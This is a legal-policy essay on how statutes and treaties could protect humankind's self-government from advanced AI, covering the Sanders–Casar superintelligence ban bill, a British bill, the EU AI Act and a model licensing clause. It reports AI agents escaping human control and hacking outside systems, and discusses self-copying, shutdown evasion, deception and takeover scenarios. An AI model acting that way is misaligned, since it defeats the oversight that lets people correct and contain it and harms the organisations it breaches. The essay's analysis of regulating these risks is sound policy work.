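A definition of collective autonomy protects people only if a statute or treaty attaches duties and penalties to it. Legislators could punish those who cause humankind to lose its survival or self-government. They could punish conduct that creates a danger of that loss. Or they could ban or license a defined activity, such as training very powerful AI systems.

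Events in 2026 tested all of these approaches on a small scale. By early September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover one breach.

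### Punishing the result

Ordinary computer-crime law deals with break-ins after they happen. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Employees who start a test usually expect the AI agents to stay inside it, so if the agents hack outside computers, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone intended it. The victims could still sue. But criminal law has trouble with these cases even though the victims survived and the courts are open, and after a takeover there might be no surviving victims or open courts.

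States could make convictions easier by not requiring prosecutors to prove intent. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called for executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Such a rule would not restrict research until it hurt somebody. It could also change behavior before a catastrophe, because an executive who might go to prison if one of her systems hacked a hospital would have a reason to contain them long before one could take over a country.

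That argument assumes that dangerous systems cause small disasters before large ones, and that companies can't hide the small ones. Prosecutors would have no harm to prosecute before control was lost if a system behaved well until nobody could stop it, or if people handed over control gradually and each step left them slightly better off.

### Punishing the danger

Britain already has an endangerment offence for computer misuse. Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2015, covers anyone who intentionally or recklessly creates a significant risk of serious damage through an unauthorised act on a computer. The damage can be in any country, and it includes loss of life and disruption to supplies of food, water or energy. If the act threatens lives or national security, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

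This offence is close to the one a reckless developer should face, but it probably would not apply to her. It requires her to know that her act is unauthorised, and a company is entitled to run its own system on its own machines. The Act also does not list damage to self-government, although a court might treat some attacks on a government as damage to national security.

A legislator could remove the word "unauthorised" and add self-government to the list. The definition of ecocide shows that drafters can write an offence of this kind for international law too. Proving a danger that never materialised is harder. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court found it unconstitutionally vague because judges had to imagine a typical example of each crime and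 guess how risky it was. It said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a person's actual conduct.

An American law against endangering humankind would therefore have a stronger basis if the court had test results from the actual system. Somebody would have to run those tests before release, and a law that required this would be close to a licensing system.

### The bill to ban superintelligence in the United States

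On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It combines several bans and controls:

- *Superintelligence*: nobody may build or deploy a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
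- *Precursor traits*: nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to automate AI research, deceive humans, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- *Advanced AI*: work on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations must stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and has set clear rules.
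- *Charters*: after the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI needs a charter from the department.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the definition, the pause and the charters. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

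The sponsors compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If anything, nuclear law is harsher, since the Atomic Energy Act now sets a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in building an atomic weapon without authority. The comparison is also somewhat flawed because experts could disagree about whether an AI system was superintelligent even after examining it, whereas an inspector can recognize a bomb.

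The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders released with the announcement on 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its model Astra that day, and that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it did, the proposed ban would have covered a product already on sale. The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance.

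"Disempowerment of humanity" is the part of the bill closest to collective autonomy. It would cover a system capable of a bloodless takeover, and a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone had died or would die. The summary gave the example of overthrowing or undermining the US government, which a court could recognise more easily than the disempowerment of a whole species. But it would be hard to prove that a system was capable of either, because nobody can safely test this by letting the system try.

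The other half of the definition, about cognitive performance, protects human primacy rather than self-government, so it would ban even systems that people could easily switch off. But in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar himself described superintelligence as AI so powerful that it goes beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off". The bill would be easier to defend if its definition were closer to that description.

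Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, according to the Associated Press report *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, published in Fortune (2026). One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, works on safety at OpenAI and said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. A milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would only have a federal agency publish guidelines on using AI agents safely, which Common Dreams notes would be voluntary.

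### Whether the bill would ban AI already in use

In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would criminalise today's AI for what later systems might do. His argument is about the bill's list of precursor traits rather than its definition of superintelligence. The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. In September the bill's sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By the sponsors' own account, then, the leading developers already have systems that the bill would prohibit.

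He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. People could argue about whether doubling the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a system that automates research has the trait either way. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

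Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Other supporters accept that people disagree about the definition of superintelligence. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's point that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. The petition adds that it may be too late to act by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent.

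Yampolskiy's point is correct, and it answers the charge that the bill is vague. Courts rely on experts to decide whether a drug is safe or a building is sound. But Schlangen's main complaint is that the bill is too broad. If today's models clearly have the first trait, the wording is clear enough, and the question is whether Congress wants to ban them. The sponsors could reply that they want to stop the leading companies from going further, but a pause would achieve that, and companies could resume work under a charter. The ban on precursor traits has no such end date, and since it covers possession, it might apply to a university that downloaded a capable model to study its safety.

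The bill's list of traits would work better as a list of reasons to require a licence. A developer whose system could speed up AI research would then have to show how she meant to control it, and the department could refuse the licence. Casar may be moving towards a narrower bill. He has suggested a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, where AI designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might attract some Republicans.

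### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech proposing a new law. Bills introduced this way rarely pass without the government's help.

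Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They also wanted Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons had scheduled the bill's next debate, its second reading, for 13 November.

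British governments have sometimes moved much faster to ban a technology. On 15 November 2001, the High Court ruled that existing law on embryos did not cover those created by cloning. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks. In one sentence, the Act made it an offence to place in a woman an embryo created otherwise than by fertilisation. Ministers could act quickly because almost everyone opposed cloned babies and the drafters could describe the forbidden act without defining a clone. A law on superintelligence might likewise be easier to pass if it prohibited something people do, such as running a training process above a certain size, and used the word "superintelligence" only in its title.

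### Loss of control under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is already binding law. It does not ban superintelligence, but it gives companies extra duties if their general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The term refers to a danger that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the American bill.

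The Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, more directly lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition describes well how a takeover might begin, but it doesn't cover the public's dependence on the model. It would not apply to a ministry that could no longer work without an AI system if that system were perfectly obedient.

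Companies with such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate the models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission has to show only negligence to impose a fine, and the penalties do not include prison. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion.

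The agent escapes may become the first large test of these powers. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests, according to The Next Web in October. Article 2 contains an exclusion for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its purpose was to protect scientists from paperwork, but a company experimenting with an unreleased model could argue that the exclusion covers its work.

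The Commission could reply in two ways. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that broke into real companies were no longer in a laboratory. This is the weaker reply, because the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data, and an accident hardly fits that definition. The stronger reply is that Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The word "development" would mean very little if everything before the sale were exempt. The EU's courts may eventually have to decide.

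The exemption doesn't suit a law against losing control because an AI system, unlike a dangerous drug, may be able to leave the laboratory by itself. The Act also excludes systems for military, defence or national security purposes, where a loss of control could be especially serious.

### Calls for a treaty

AI was a main subject at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's institute. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards and more international cooperation. US President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Roll Call reports that he described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

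On 23 November, Guterres went further and called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Governments are not clearly moving in that direction. In September, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. The British parliamentarians were therefore asking their government to work through the G20 when it had just recommended nearly the opposite of what they wanted.

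Casar acknowledges another objection, that a pause in one country is unwise without an agreement that binds the others. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. An American ban might make those talks easier, because a country that has stopped its own companies can ask others to do the same without seeming to seek an advantage, but a rival that expected to gain from the pause would have less reason to sign.

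The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 may be a better model for a treaty than a bare ban on superintelligence. It prohibits any toxic chemical unless it is for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, so nobody can avoid the ban by inventing a new poison. It also lists particular chemicals that companies must declare and inspectors may check. This combination of a broad prohibition and an exact list has brought in 193 states. But negotiating the convention took more than a decade, and Guterres is asking for a framework in one year.

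### A model clause

A national legislature could combine a licence for dangerous systems with a separate rule for public powers. A short version might read:

1. *Protected interest.* This law protects the survival of humankind and the ability of people, by decisions they make together, to take back any public power they have delegated to machines.
2. *Act and threshold.* Nobody may train, run or release a listed AI system without a licence or in breach of its conditions. A listed system is one whose training takes 10^25 or more operations, or one that the authority has found, in published tests, able to copy itself to other computers, evade shutdown, or substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.
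3. *Public powers.* A public body may delegate a power to an AI system only if it can resume that power within 30 days and proves this in a yearly drill. The authority must assess the combined effect of all such delegations.
4. *Fault.* Anyone who knowingly or recklessly breaks section 2, or hides a test result or risk estimate from the authority, commits an offence, whether or not harm follows. Expected benefits are no defence.
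5. *Defendants.* Companies are liable, and so are the executives and officials who made or approved the decision. People who merely use a system are not. The armed forces have no exemption.
6. *Enforcer.* An independent authority, answerable to the legislature, may inspect, suspend or shut down any listed system. Courts may cancel a delegation that breaks section 3, and any citizen may ask a court to order the authority to act.

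The authority could grant a licence for a useful but risky system, so a developer would have to argue for its benefits before building it. Under section 4, she could not use those benefits afterwards as an excuse for building it without a licence. Section 3 leads to a court order instead of a prison sentence, because an official who automates a welfare office rarely deserves prison.

### How the clause handles the four cases

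Suppose that people who want everyone dead train a large system to help them design a pathogen. They would be guilty as soon as they began training without a licence, even if they had not yet acquired any biological material. The prosecution would not need to prove that they hated any particular group. If they instead used a company's licensed system through an ordinary account, the clause would not apply to them, though the law on conspiracy to murder would. The company would be liable only if it had broken its licence, for instance by removing a safeguard.

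The offence best fits a reckless release. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that her system will kill everyone commits it when she trains or releases the system without permission. Nobody has to prove that the 10% figure was right. Withholding a written record of that figure from the authority would also be an offence. But if she disclosed everything, got a licence and obeyed its conditions, she would be innocent even if the system escaped. The failure would then be the authority's, and other states could ask whether its government had exercised due diligence.

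A bloodless takeover would also begin with someone training or running a listed system, so the police could intervene while they still had the power to stop it. The defence could not argue that people would be comfortable afterwards. The clause also has to cover a general who builds an army of obedient robots, which is why Section 5 matters here. Most governments would try to delete the sentence about the armed forces, and the clause would be much weaker without it.

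In a gradual handover, a tax office, a court system and an army might each pass its own drill by borrowing trained staff from the other two. Because the authority has to look at all three delegations together, it could refuse the last one or require the government to train more people, even if nobody has committed a crime. The same clause might also stop a government from keeping an AI system that everyone likes and that works better than officials ever did, which is a real drawback of requiring that people stay able to replace it.

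### The charge of vagueness

"Public power" and "decisions they make together" are at least as vague as "superintelligence", as critics of the American bill could object. But nobody can go to prison for breaching section 1, which only helps judges interpret the rest. The offences depend on whether a developer had a licence and whether she hid something, and an ordinary jury can decide both. A developer who is unsure whether her system is on the list can ask the authority before going ahead. Recklessness also has a modest role, covering a developer who suspects that her system is above the threshold and avoids finding out.

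This solves the vagueness problem partly by moving discretion from judges to regulators. Somebody still has to decide what "substantially help" means in a test, and an official could use the phrase against a company he disliked. Publishing the tests in advance and allowing appeals would limit such abuse.

Exact thresholds also go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a system that takes 10^25 operations to train now would, four years later, take:

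10^25 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^23

It would have the same abilities but fall far below the limit. The ability tests are meant to catch such systems, but they work only on systems the authority knows about, so the authority would have to keep lowering the limit. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold. However, lowering the limit would mean that a greater number of harmless projects need a licence.

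### What the clause misses

Much of the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe operates through private choices. If companies replaced nearly all their workers, and machines produced most of what people read and watched, citizens might legally keep every public power but have little influence over how anyone used it. Section 3 does not cover such choices. Extending it to every private business would require even a bakery to show that it could operate without its ordering software. A narrower extension to companies that supply food, water, electricity or money seems reasonable, but it would leave out AI's effect on culture, which may be the hardest to reverse.

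A licensing authority could also lead to the loss of autonomy it is meant to prevent. Whoever controlled it would decide who may build the most powerful systems, and a president who wanted to stay in office could license only his allies. A small number of licensed companies might become as hard to overrule as the systems they built. Making the authority answer to the legislature and the courts would help, as would separating the power to license from the power to inspect. Someone who trusts governments less than AI developers could reasonably think that this danger outweighs the benefits. The case for licensing depends on voters being able to replace a bad regulator, which they can do at least for now.

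The authority may itself come to depend on AI. Human inspectors cannot read the billions of numbers inside a model, so they would probably use other AI systems to run the tests. The inspectors would need their own yearly drill without those systems, and it is not clear that they could pass it.

Finally, Britain could not enforce the clause in other countries. A company that was refused a British licence could train its system in a country that required none, and the system could reach British computers over the internet. Britain could prosecute its own citizens for taking part and bar the company from its market, but it could not shut down the data centre. British law would not make an agent that escaped from there any less dangerous.
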